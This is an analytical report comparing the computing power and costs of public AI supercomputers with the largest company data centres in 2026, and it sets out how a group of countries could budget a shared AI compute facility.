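Public AI machines cost roughly as much per unit of computing power as the largest company sites, but they are much smaller. In spring 2026 the largest known AI data centre, New Carlisle in Indiana, had almost 130 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. By November the largest was Colossus 2, with about 270 times as much as Isambard-AI.

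These ratios compare a public machine with all the computing capacity at a company's site. The gap is smaller when the machine is compared with only the training run that produces a finished model. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year needed fairly modest training runs, which a machine like JUPITER could complete in about four months.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

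Companies often keep the details of their data centres secret, so Epoch AI estimates them from outside. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually around the buildings or on the roofs. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this they work out the site's IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw.

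They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. If a company has not disclosed which chips a site uses, they assume it installed the types it had bought about three months earlier. They convert the chip count to H100-equivalents using peak 8-bit speed.

Air quality permits provide a check on these estimates. Data centres normally need one for their diesel backup generators, and it lists the generators' number and capacity. At Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas, six estimates of the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough without satellite images. Its author had worked on Epoch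 AI's database, so it is not an outside review of the method.

The method can produce large errors if researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they had applied their cooling-tower model to a different type of equipment. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so it probably does not cover New Carlisle, which Amazon owns.

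Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power for sites that set size records to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Its estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more accurate than most, because the owner, SpaceXAI, has disclosed chip types and numbers. Even if that estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.3, Colossus 2 would still have between 210 and 350 times the computing power of Isambard-AI, compared with the central estimate of 270.

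The cost estimates are weaker evidence, because Epoch AI does not know what each company paid. It multiplies the IT power of every site by the same $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, gives a cost of $9.0 billion for a 237-megawatt site, which matches that rate. The estimates therefore do not reflect any discounts that individual companies negotiated.

### The largest sites in 2026

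According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity in spring 2026, at a capital cost of $35 billion. The 1.1 gigawatts seems to include cooling and other overhead, since $35 billion corresponds to about 0.92 gigawatts of computing equipment.

Two other sites have since passed one million H100-equivalents. The table's sizes come from Epoch AI's live database, dated 23 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its costs are based on the rate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

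| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $47 billion | $32,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31 billion | $31,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39 billion | $48,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | $26 billion | $33,000 |
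| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24 billion | $31,000 |

Epoch AI had also published projections for these sites in June, some of which were wrong. New Carlisle and Abilene reached almost exactly their projected size, and Colossus 2 ended up a third larger than projected. But Prometheus was projected to reach one million H100-equivalents by October and had 770,000 in November. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa was projected to have 990,000 by mid-November but was not among the five largest sites. Projections for a single site can therefore be wrong by a quarter or more within six months.

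A site's total may also differ from the size of one training cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies, and any owner may use part of a site to run finished models. Companies can connect several sites for one training run, but Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and says nobody has yet demonstrated it at the largest scale.

### How fast the record grows

The computing power of the largest site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling roughly every seven months. This trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI's researchers tested it by adding random errors to their data, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

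Isambard-AI shows how quickly a public machine falls behind the largest company sites. When its regular users began work in August 2025, the largest company site was about 55 times the size of Isambard-AI. The ratio rose to 127 by March 2026 and about 270 by November.

A public buyer should expect to fall behind during construction too. Isambard-AI took 23 months from the first call to regular use, and a record that doubles every seven months grows almost tenfold in that time. Companies do not always build faster, but they build far more in the same period. Epoch AI found that companies at the sites it tracked in 2025 took, or expected to take, between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, 200 times Isambard-AI's power.

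Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Around the beginning of 2028, QTS Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million. A machine of Isambard-AI's size would have about 1/680 of Hyperion's computing power.

The public share of AI computing has shrunk as companies have built more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) studied about 500 machines and found that companies' share of their total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The public share is probably lower worldwide than in this sample. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. JUPITER and Isambard-AI together have about 29,000, less than 0.2 per cent of that total.

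### The gap in money

The US estimate of $2.65 billion over six years is about a thirteenth of the estimated $35 billion cost of New Carlisle in spring 2026. The table compares the other programmes with the same figure.

| Programme | Sum | In dollars | Share of New Carlisle's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR plan, six years | $2.65 billion | $2.65 billion | 1/13 |
| UK: first stage of AIRR, its expansion and the Edinburgh machine | £2.05 billion | $2.7 billion | 1/13 |
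| EU: AI factories and antennas | €2.6 billion | $2.9 billion | 1/12 |
| Canada: whole compute strategy | C$2.83 billion | $2.0 billion | 1/17 |
| India: computing budget | ₹4,563 crore | $0.5 billion | 1/66 |

The five programmes add up to about $11 billion, less than a third of the cost of this site. That total includes the American plan, which Congress never funded, and British and Canadian money that is still unspent.

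These ratios understate the gap, because the programme budgets include costs that the $35 billion does not. The US estimate, for example, includes six years of running costs and leaves only about $1 billion for hardware. At Epoch AI's usual split, servers and their network account for about $24 billion of New Carlisle's cost, about 24 times the US hardware budget.

The yearly cost gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including the repayment of capital. At that rate, New Carlisle would have cost about $7.8 billion a year at its spring size, and the six-year US budget would have covered about four months.

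Companies also spend such sums on renting computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. At that maximum, one year's rent would be more than five times the cost of the US plan.

### The gap in chips

Comparing computing power avoids the problem that budgets cover different items. The figures for public machines use the 8-bit conversion factors that Epoch AI uses for company sites.

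| Machine or group of machines | H100-equivalents | Share of New Carlisle, spring 2026 | Share of Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeluXina-AI, under contract | 2,550 | 1/275 | 1/580 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1/130 | 1/270 |
| Canada's planned supercomputer, if it uses chips like MeluXina-AI's | 9,400–13,700 | 1/75 to 1/51 | 1/160 to 1/110 |
| India: Yotta's B200s, the largest group of identical chips | 18,600 | 1/38 | 1/79 |
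| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1/29 | 1/61 |
| US: NAIRR plan at full capacity, if it uses A100s | 20,000–26,000 | 1/35 to 1/27 | 1/73 to 1/57 |
| India: all the chips on offer | 51,000 | 1/14 | 1/29 |
| UK: target for AIRR in 2030 | 109,000 | 1/6 | 1/14 |

The last three rows describe computing spread over several sites, so their ratios understate how far the programmes fall below a training cluster. The British target is also for 2030, and by then the largest company site will probably be several times the size of Colossus 2.

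The US Department of Energy plans a research machine, Solstice, with 100,000 chips, which may be the closest a government comes to a frontier-scale cluster. If its chips are as fast as those in MeluXina-AI, it will have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth as many as Colossus 2.

Public machines in Europe are small even compared with commercial sites outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Sines, Portugal, which Microsoft uses, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, a third more than JUPITER. Estimates for smaller sites can be off by a factor of 1.5, so the two may be about equal. Huawei's site in Horinger, China, has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as JUPITER has.

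### The gap in training time

Differences in chip count can be expressed as differences in the time needed for the same training run. This example assumes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It also assumes that the run reaches 40 per cent of that peak.

For Isambard-AI, the working speed is

5,448 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 2.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

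and the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (2.16 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 46 million seconds, or about 540 days.

With 700,000 H100-equivalents, New Carlisle would run at about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and finish in 360,000 seconds, or just over four days.

| Machine | 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit | 10²⁶ FLOP, 8-bit | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeluXina-AI | 1,150 days | 570 days | 5,700 days |
| Isambard-AI | 540 days | 270 days | 2,700 days |
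| Yotta's 8,192 B200s | 160 days | 80 days | 790 days |
| JUPITER | 120 days | 60 days | 610 days |
| New Carlisle, spring 2026 | 4 days | 2 days | 21 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 2 days | 1 day | 10 days |

The last column is for a training run the size of the one for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to complete it, longer than the five years of service the government planned to fund. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the time, but the run would still take up most of those five years.

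The times for public machines are optimistic because they assume that one team has the whole machine. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and all of them would have to stop during the run. If the government reserved a tenth of the machine for the 10²⁶ FLOP run instead, the run would take almost 15 years. In a more realistic 90 days of exclusive use, at the speeds used above, Isambard-AI could complete a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and JUPITER could complete one of 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

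The times for company sites are optimistic too. To achieve them, a company would have to stop all other work on the site, and it is harder to keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy on one program than a few thousand. In practice, a company would probably use part of the site for several weeks. It could run other experiments on the rest at the same time, which the owner of a small machine cannot do.

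### Unit prices explain little of the gap

Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle, $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, work out to $50,000 each. The British government paid a similar amount for Isambard-AI, $55,000 per H100-equivalent, but bought far fewer of them.

This match is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI uses one price per gigawatt for every site, so its estimated cost per H100-equivalent depends on how much computing a site's chips do per watt. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon chips, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 has almost 1,200, so its estimated cost is lower, at $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

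The comparison with the newest sites is less favourable to public buyers. Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI costs about $35,500 per H100-equivalent, excluding the building. That is about 60 per cent more than the servers and network at Colossus 2, which cost about $22,000 per H100-equivalent using Epoch AI's cost breakdown. Part of the difference is that the MeluXina-AI contract includes maintenance. JUPITER, however, cost $12,900 per H100-equivalent, less than any company site in the table.

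At the lower price, EuroHPC JU's budget for MeluXina-AI would have bought about 4,100 H100-equivalents instead of 2,550, but Colossus 2 would still be 360 times as large. A joint facility could save a useful amount through better purchasing, but it would need a much larger budget to come close to the size of a company site.

### Modest final training runs

The size of these sites may exaggerate how much computing it takes to train a leading model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more from the same amount of computing.

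The total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified this after the article appeared. Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay among the leaders in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

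On these figures, a public budget could cover the final training run for such a model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours under the 16-bit assumptions above. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 5 per cent of the six-year US estimate. With 8-bit numbers, the cost could fall to $70 million. Anthropic had earlier disclosed a training cost that a public budget could also cover. It told Ethan Mollick, who had written an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train". Mollick added this to the article, and the blogger Willison (2025) reposted it.

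Kaplan's statement is only about "most" models, however, so Anthropic's strongest ones may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that Fable 5, one of the company's largest models, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an outsider's guess, and Anthropic has not given figures for individual models that could confirm or refute it.

The statement also describes what Anthropic can do with its own methods, many of which are secret. A public team using published methods would probably need more computing to produce an equally capable model, so 10²⁶ FLOP is an optimistic figure for a newcomer. How much more computing it would need is unknown.

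### Experiments and customers

Companies use most of their computing for things other than final training runs. Anthropic probably had access to more than 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of 16-bit peak speed, that is enough for about 125 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Anthropic released far fewer models than that, so it must have used almost all of this capacity for other work.

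Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. A final training run at $140 million would be less than 2 per cent of the bill.

Kaplan does not dispute that research takes a great deal of computing. 凤凰网 reports that the article calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. The 10²⁶ figure already includes the reinforcement learning behind a released model, so that should not be added again. But Anthropic maintains thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and testing them takes computing that no single model's total includes.

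Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for about 12 per cent of all research computing at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, if its video models are left out. This is close to the share at OpenAI. The uncertainty is large, with a range from 6 to 24 per cent. If a public programme had the same 12 per cent share, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of research computing in total, which would occupy JUPITER for 2.7 years or Isambard-AI for 12 years.

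Some of this research goes into better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for final runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computing needed doubled every year. A programme with only enough computing for the final run would therefore depend on other people's discoveries.

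It might still do useful work on that basis. Barnett's analysis also suggests that limits on computing would not slow innovation dramatically, since many advances need little of it. Some companies already work with far less than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Companies with less computing try to compensate by using it more efficiently. But a tenth of a leading company's computing is far more than Isambard-AI can supply.

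The other big difference between a company and a public centre is that a company has paying customers. Anthropic's computing costs equalled 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). A public centre that gives its computing away has no such income, but it also does not have to run models for millions of people. Excluding the computing used to serve customers narrows the gap only a little. If a third of Anthropic's 1 million H100-equivalents served customers, about 670,000 would be left for research and training, which is 28 times as many as JUPITER has and more than 120 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

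## Using the figures to budget a joint facility

Few plans for shared international AI computing use the prices of national programmes to work out a budget. Most mention these programmes to show how small they are or to give examples of how to organise access. National prices are a good guide to the cost of a joint centre with about 5,000 H100-equivalents and a rough guide for one with 50,000. For a site as large as a leading company's, a planner has to rely on estimates of what companies pay.

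### How existing proposals use national programmes

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed budget. It proposes a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics research centre near Geneva, at a cost of €31.5 billion over three years. Of this, €24.5 billion would pay for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", the network between them and the buildings, and €7 billion for staff, energy and other running costs. It calculates these sums from chip prices and building costs, not from what European governments had paid. It mentions the EuroHPC AI factories only as a contrast, putting its own plan at about ten times their size.

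Each superchip contains two GPUs, so the laboratory would have about 1 million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $27,000 each. That is half of what Britain paid per H100-equivalent for Isambard-AI and about 15 per cent less than Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The budget is therefore enough only if a new public body can buy more cheaply than an experienced company.

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues kept the earlier estimate of €30–35 billion and wrote that the AI factories are too small and dispersed to develop the most capable models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly contrasts national projects costing a few billion dollars with the $700 billion or more that five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

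*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* instead treats public machines as assets that countries could pool, and values the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. But most of the chips it counts are for five planned gigafactories, each due to have over 100,000 chips by 2027. As of June 2026, nobody had started building any of them, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Planners should count only machines that are under contract.

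Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a proposed cluster for US allies alongside NAIRR, AIRR and EuroHPC. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends NAIRR and EuroHPC as models for giving developing countries access to computing, though this recommendation concerns organisation more than cost.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* uses an American AI company as its benchmark. It describes a $500 billion project for a group of mid-sized democracies, in which 3 million recent Nvidia chips and their data centres cost $275–300 billion. That is $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, close to the $90,000 in the MeluXina-AI contract, which excludes the building. Leicht warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot", but the match suggests the price per chip is realistic.

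The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion, but cites no national computing price where it sets that range. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres defended the $3 billion target by saying it was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

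The fund would mainly help countries with almost no AI capacity, and would pay for skills and data as well as computing. Most of these countries are among 92 that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small island states. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. Even if a country spent all of it on hardware, it could buy only about 650 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each.

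None of these proposals appears to start from a national price per chip or per hour.

### From purpose to price

A planner who wants to use the national prices can work in seven steps:

1. State what the facility is for, and whether it will train large models.
2. Work out how many H100-hours this takes in a year. An H100-hour is the use of one H100-equivalent for one hour.
3. Decide whether to own a machine, pay for part of another country's, or rent.
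4. Take the price of the national programme closest in purpose and size.
5. Add the costs which that price leaves out.
6. Set each country's share of the cost and of the computing time.
7. Compare the planned size with the company sites that will exist when the facility opens.

Suppose several countries want a centre that gives 3,000 researchers 10,000 H100-hours each per year. That is slightly less than the average on Isambard-AI. They also want to test ten new AI models a year, at an assumed 500,000 H100-hours per model. The total is 35 million H100-hours a year. An H100 in use 80 per cent of the time supplies about 7,000 hours a year, so the centre needs 5,000 H100-equivalents.

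Testing takes only a seventh of these hours, but if the testers have two weeks to report on a model, they need about 1,500 chips throughout, or 30 per cent of the machine. The centre must then be able to interrupt other users at short notice or keep some chips idle.

Owning and renting are close in cost at this size. Renting 35 million hours at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 price of completed H100 rentals, would cost $96 million a year. Owning the machine would cost between $68 million and $100 million a year over five years, at the prices used below. Renting also leaves the supplier with the old chips, as in India's tender, so it suits a group of countries unsure how many users will come.

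A country that needs only a few million hours a year could pay for part of another country's machine, as Norway and Czechia did with LUMI-AI. If the countries only want to run finished models, they may not need a new machine. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how AI laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing in several countries to offer Apertus, a Swiss language model, to users worldwide. Running a model does not need the fast connections that training does, because each request can go to a different site.

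Isambard-AI is the best reference for a centre that owns its machine, because its price includes a data centre and its chip count is exact. MeluXina-AI is a better guide to the price of current chips. The NAIRR plan's $15 million a year is a useful starting figure for training and user support.

### Three sizes

The table uses $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a round figure near both the price of Isambard-AI and Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle. Yearly running costs range from 7 per cent of the purchase price, as for Isambard-AI, to 20 per cent, the NAIRR Task Force's ceiling.

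| Facility | H100-equivalents | Purchase | Running cost per year | Five-year total | H100-hours per year at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and testing centre | 5,000 | $250 million | $18–50 million | $340–500 million | 35 million |
| Large research centre | 50,000 | $2.5 billion | $175–500 million | $3.4–5.0 billion | 350 million |
| Match for New Carlisle in spring 2026 | 700,000 | $35 billion | $2.5–7.0 billion | $47–70 billion | 4.9 billion |

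The estimate for the access centre is the most reliable, because several governments have bought machines of roughly this size. It may be too high for a buyer today. At MeluXina-AI's price of $35,500 per H100-equivalent, the hardware would cost about $180 million, but the countries would still need a building.

The research centre would be about twice the size of JUPITER, the largest machine in the five programmes with a known chip count. Its cost estimate assumes that the price per chip would stay the same if a public buyer ordered ten times as many chips. A large order should bring a discount, but a site drawing about 50 megawatts may need an expensive new grid connection. Under the 16-bit assumptions used earlier, the centre could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. If final runs took 12 per cent of its research computing, as Epoch AI estimates for MiniMax, one such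 run and the experiments needed for it would occupy the centre for about 20 months.

For the largest site, the percentages probably overstate running costs. Epoch AI's model implies about $650 million a year for a commercial site of New Carlisle's size, compared with $7 billion at the American ceiling of 20 per cent. At the commercial rate, the five-year total would be about $38 billion. The 20 per cent rate comes from centres with far fewer chips and many outside users to support, so it is a poor guide to a site with 700,000 chips.

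### Costs to add to the national price

The running costs above cover staff who operate the machine and help its users, but not researchers who develop models. For a facility that trains its own models, these researchers are the largest missing cost. Research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a leading model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

Estimates of staff pay differ widely. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, or €1.5 billion a year. Leicht expects a similar number of people to cost about $65 billion over four years, or $16 billion a year, almost ten times as much. Leicht reaches the higher figure by assuming that the project must outbid American companies and compensate recruits for the shares they give up. An access centre avoids this cost because its users' own employers pay them.

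Security is harder to price. Juijn and colleagues call for strong security but do not list it as a separate cost. The closest figure from the five national programmes is the C$95 million (about $68 million) that Canada originally set aside for a separate secure site. The joint centre may need something similar if companies are to hand over unreleased models for testing. That would add about a quarter to the purchase price of a 5,000-unit machine.

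The host country may also have to pay for a building and a power connection. Epoch AI's figure for these is $12 million per megawatt, and Juijn and colleagues use €14 million (about $16 million). At those rates, a five-megawatt site would cost $60–80 million. This would be on top of a price like MeluXina-AI's, but Isambard-AI's price already includes the data centre.

Tax could also add a large sum. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax on equipment, because most American states exempt data centres. If a joint site cost $35 billion and its host charged 20 per cent VAT on everything, the bill would rise by $7 billion. The member governments should settle any exemption before they compare possible hosts.

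Finally, the chips need replacing after five or six years, while the building lasts much longer. Servers and their network make up about 68 per cent of capital cost in Epoch AI's model, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America figure of 80 per cent for computing equipment. Replacing the equipment in the 5,000-unit centre once, at the original price, would therefore cost $170–200 million. With the initial $250 million and ten years of running costs, the total is $600–950 million, so a government that approves only the initial sum has funded less than half of the ten-year programme.

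### Dividing the cost and the computing time

The simplest rule is EuroHPC's, under which funders receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. Suppose four countries pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the access centre's five-year cost. The country with the smallest share pays $34–50 million and receives 3.5 million H100-hours a year. If the members first set aside 5 million hours a year for testing models, it receives 3 million. The agreement should therefore state whether the testing hours come out of every country's share or only the shares of the countries that want the testing.

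The host may ask for credit for land, a building or cheap electricity. A contribution like this is worth what the other members would otherwise have to pay, which may be less than the host spent. If the host provides a new $100 million hall, but a suitable one would cost $70 million elsewhere, the credit should be $70 million.

Members also need a rule for what happens if one of them leaves. Leicht suggests that countries commit most of their resources at the start, in a form they cannot take back. For the access centre, this could mean that every member pays its share of the purchase before the order goes out. If a country with a 20 per cent share later withdrew, the gap would then be only $4–10 million a year in running costs.

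### What does not carry over

Some national prices depend on conditions that a joint facility will not have. The table shows how a planner can spot these prices in a draft budget for the 5,000-unit centre.

| What the planner copied | How it appears in the draft | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a machine in an existing building | No line for a hall or power connection | Add $60–80 million |
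| JUPITER's price per chip | $65 million for hardware | Use $180–250 million until a supplier makes a firm offer |
| Isambard-AI's timetable | Users start 23 months after the first meeting | Add time for an agreement between governments and for a joint tender |
| A low national electricity price | About $4 million a year for power | Use the host's own price, which could bring this to $12 million |
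| A purchase with no export problem | A delivery date but no export licence | Get the licence before committing to the building |

Donated computing, like an existing building, makes a programme's budget understate the full cost of its service. The American pilot's $30 million for fiscal 2026 is about $33,000 for each of its roughly 900 teams, but a joint facility without donors would have to pay more to provide the same service.

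The error from budgeting at JUPITER's price grows with the size of the project. For 50,000 H100-equivalents, a planner using that price would budget $645 million instead of $2.5 billion. At the usual price, $645 million would buy only about 13,000. A joint project may have to pay even more than the usual price. Leicht expects a new organisation to pay more than the large cloud companies, because it lacks experience in building data centres and would be competing with them for scarce chips.

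A single government can also move faster than a group. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and land permits, as well as the time several governments would need to agree on a joint project.

They also estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Much of that is lost revenue, so a public centre that does not charge its users cannot apply the figure directly. For a public buyer, the cost depends on when the chips arrive. If $250 million of equipment with a five-year life sits unused for a year, the members lose about $50 million of its value. If they have not yet ordered the chips,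 a delay may let them buy faster ones for the same money. The members should therefore have the power connection ready before they accept delivery.

Electricity prices vary widely but matter less than chip prices. Running five megawatts for a year costs $3.7 million at Epoch AI's American price and $11.7 million at the 20 pence per kilowatt-hour assumed for Isambard-AI. The $8 million difference is about 3 per cent of the purchase price. At the largest site, the same gap in electricity prices would make a difference of about $1.2 billion a year.

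A planner should also recalculate the energy cost from its inputs. Juijn and colleagues give €1.5 billion for three years of energy, but their stated power, usage and price come to about €0.9 billion. The error makes the budget safer because it overstates the cost.

A host with fast construction or cheap power may bring other costs. *The Compute Coalition* gives the United Arab Emirates the shortest building times, but it also models war insurance there at 0.5 to 1 per cent of capital cost a year, which would be $175–350 million for a $35 billion site.

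Export controls could stop the project, because most advanced AI chips come from American companies and the US government can block their sale. Leicht reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to shut off access to Fable 5, a leading American AI model, and argues that it could restrict chips just as easily if allies tried to build a competing model. But Nvidia wants to sell to many buyers, and Leicht thinks the company could persuade the government to allow the sales. The participating countries could also threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need. A 5,000-unit research centre is much less likely to provoke a ban than a site built to compete with American companies.

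The choice of members could also affect the facility's chip supply. Belfield proposes an international agreement under which only countries that meet safety and security standards could build up large numbers of advanced chips. If governments adopted such a rule, one member's failure to comply might put the whole facility's supply at risk. Buying extra chips in advance would give little protection, because chips become outdated quickly.

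The members can limit their potential loss through the order in which they spend. At Epoch AI's usual split of costs, buildings and utility works would take about $800 million of the research centre's $2.5 billion. If the members signed the building contract first and then failed to get an export licence, they would own a data centre with no chips in it. They could make the building contract conditional on the licence, or choose a building they could rent to someone else.

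### Rechecking against company sites

A budget to "match a leading site" needs to specify when the facility should match it. If the members approved the site with 700,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and built it in 24 to 42 months, it would open between December 2028 and June 2030. It would then have less than a fifth of the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion. Matching Hyperion would cost $185 billion at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or about $118 billion at the price per H100-equivalent estimated for Colossus 2.

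Public buyers have been falling behind companies for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones, so the ratio between them grew by about 40 per cent a year. The cost of the leading machines doubled roughly every year.

Even recent forecasts need checking. In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projected that the hardware for the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's estimates implied a cost of about $32 billion for the servers and network at Colossus 2, more than five times as much. Part of the difference may be that a site can contain more than one cluster, but a planner using the 2025 projection would still have asked for far too little.

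The same document projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.15 billion. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the final runs for most of its models that year cost far less, perhaps $140 million or less. The planner should therefore check site costs and training-run costs separately.

Reproducing an older result gets cheaper with time. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The 50,000-unit centre could therefore stay some distance behind the leaders without doubling its budget every year. The access centre has even less reason to keep up with the largest sites, but its members should review the testing hours each year, since new models may take more computing to run and test.

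### Could the five programmes pay for it together?

If the countries spent the five programmes' combined $11 billion entirely on hardware, they could buy 220,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the number at the largest site, but would have no money left to run them. If they set aside enough for five years of running costs, at 7 to 20 per cent of the hardware cost per year, they could buy between 110,000 and 160,000, or 16 to 23 per cent of the largest site's total.

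Much of this money is not available. Without the unfunded American plan, the total falls to about $8.1 billion, enough for 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, including running costs. Some of the remainder has already been spent on machines such as Isambard-AI, and Canada and India use part of their budgets to subsidise private companies. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) also found that the EU spreads its AI spending over several budget lines and has no consistent way of labelling it, so a planner could easily count the same money twice.

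The research centre is a more realistic aim. Britain's plans to expand AIRR and build the Edinburgh machine, and Canada's supercomputer programme, come to about $3 billion, most of it unspent. That is more than the centre's $2.5 billion purchase price and close to the low estimate of $3.4 billion for five years. But both governments would have to give up machines they promised at home, and Canada would also have to change its rule that Canadian institutions decide who uses the computing.

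The EU's gigafactory programme comes closer to the cost of the largest site. It offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. The total is about $34 billion, almost the purchase price of 700,000 H100-equivalents. However, two-thirds of it depends on investors who will want a return, and the programme may split the money among up to seven sites. With seven, each would get about $4.8 billion, enough for the 50,000-unit research centre and five years of running costs at nearly the highest rate.
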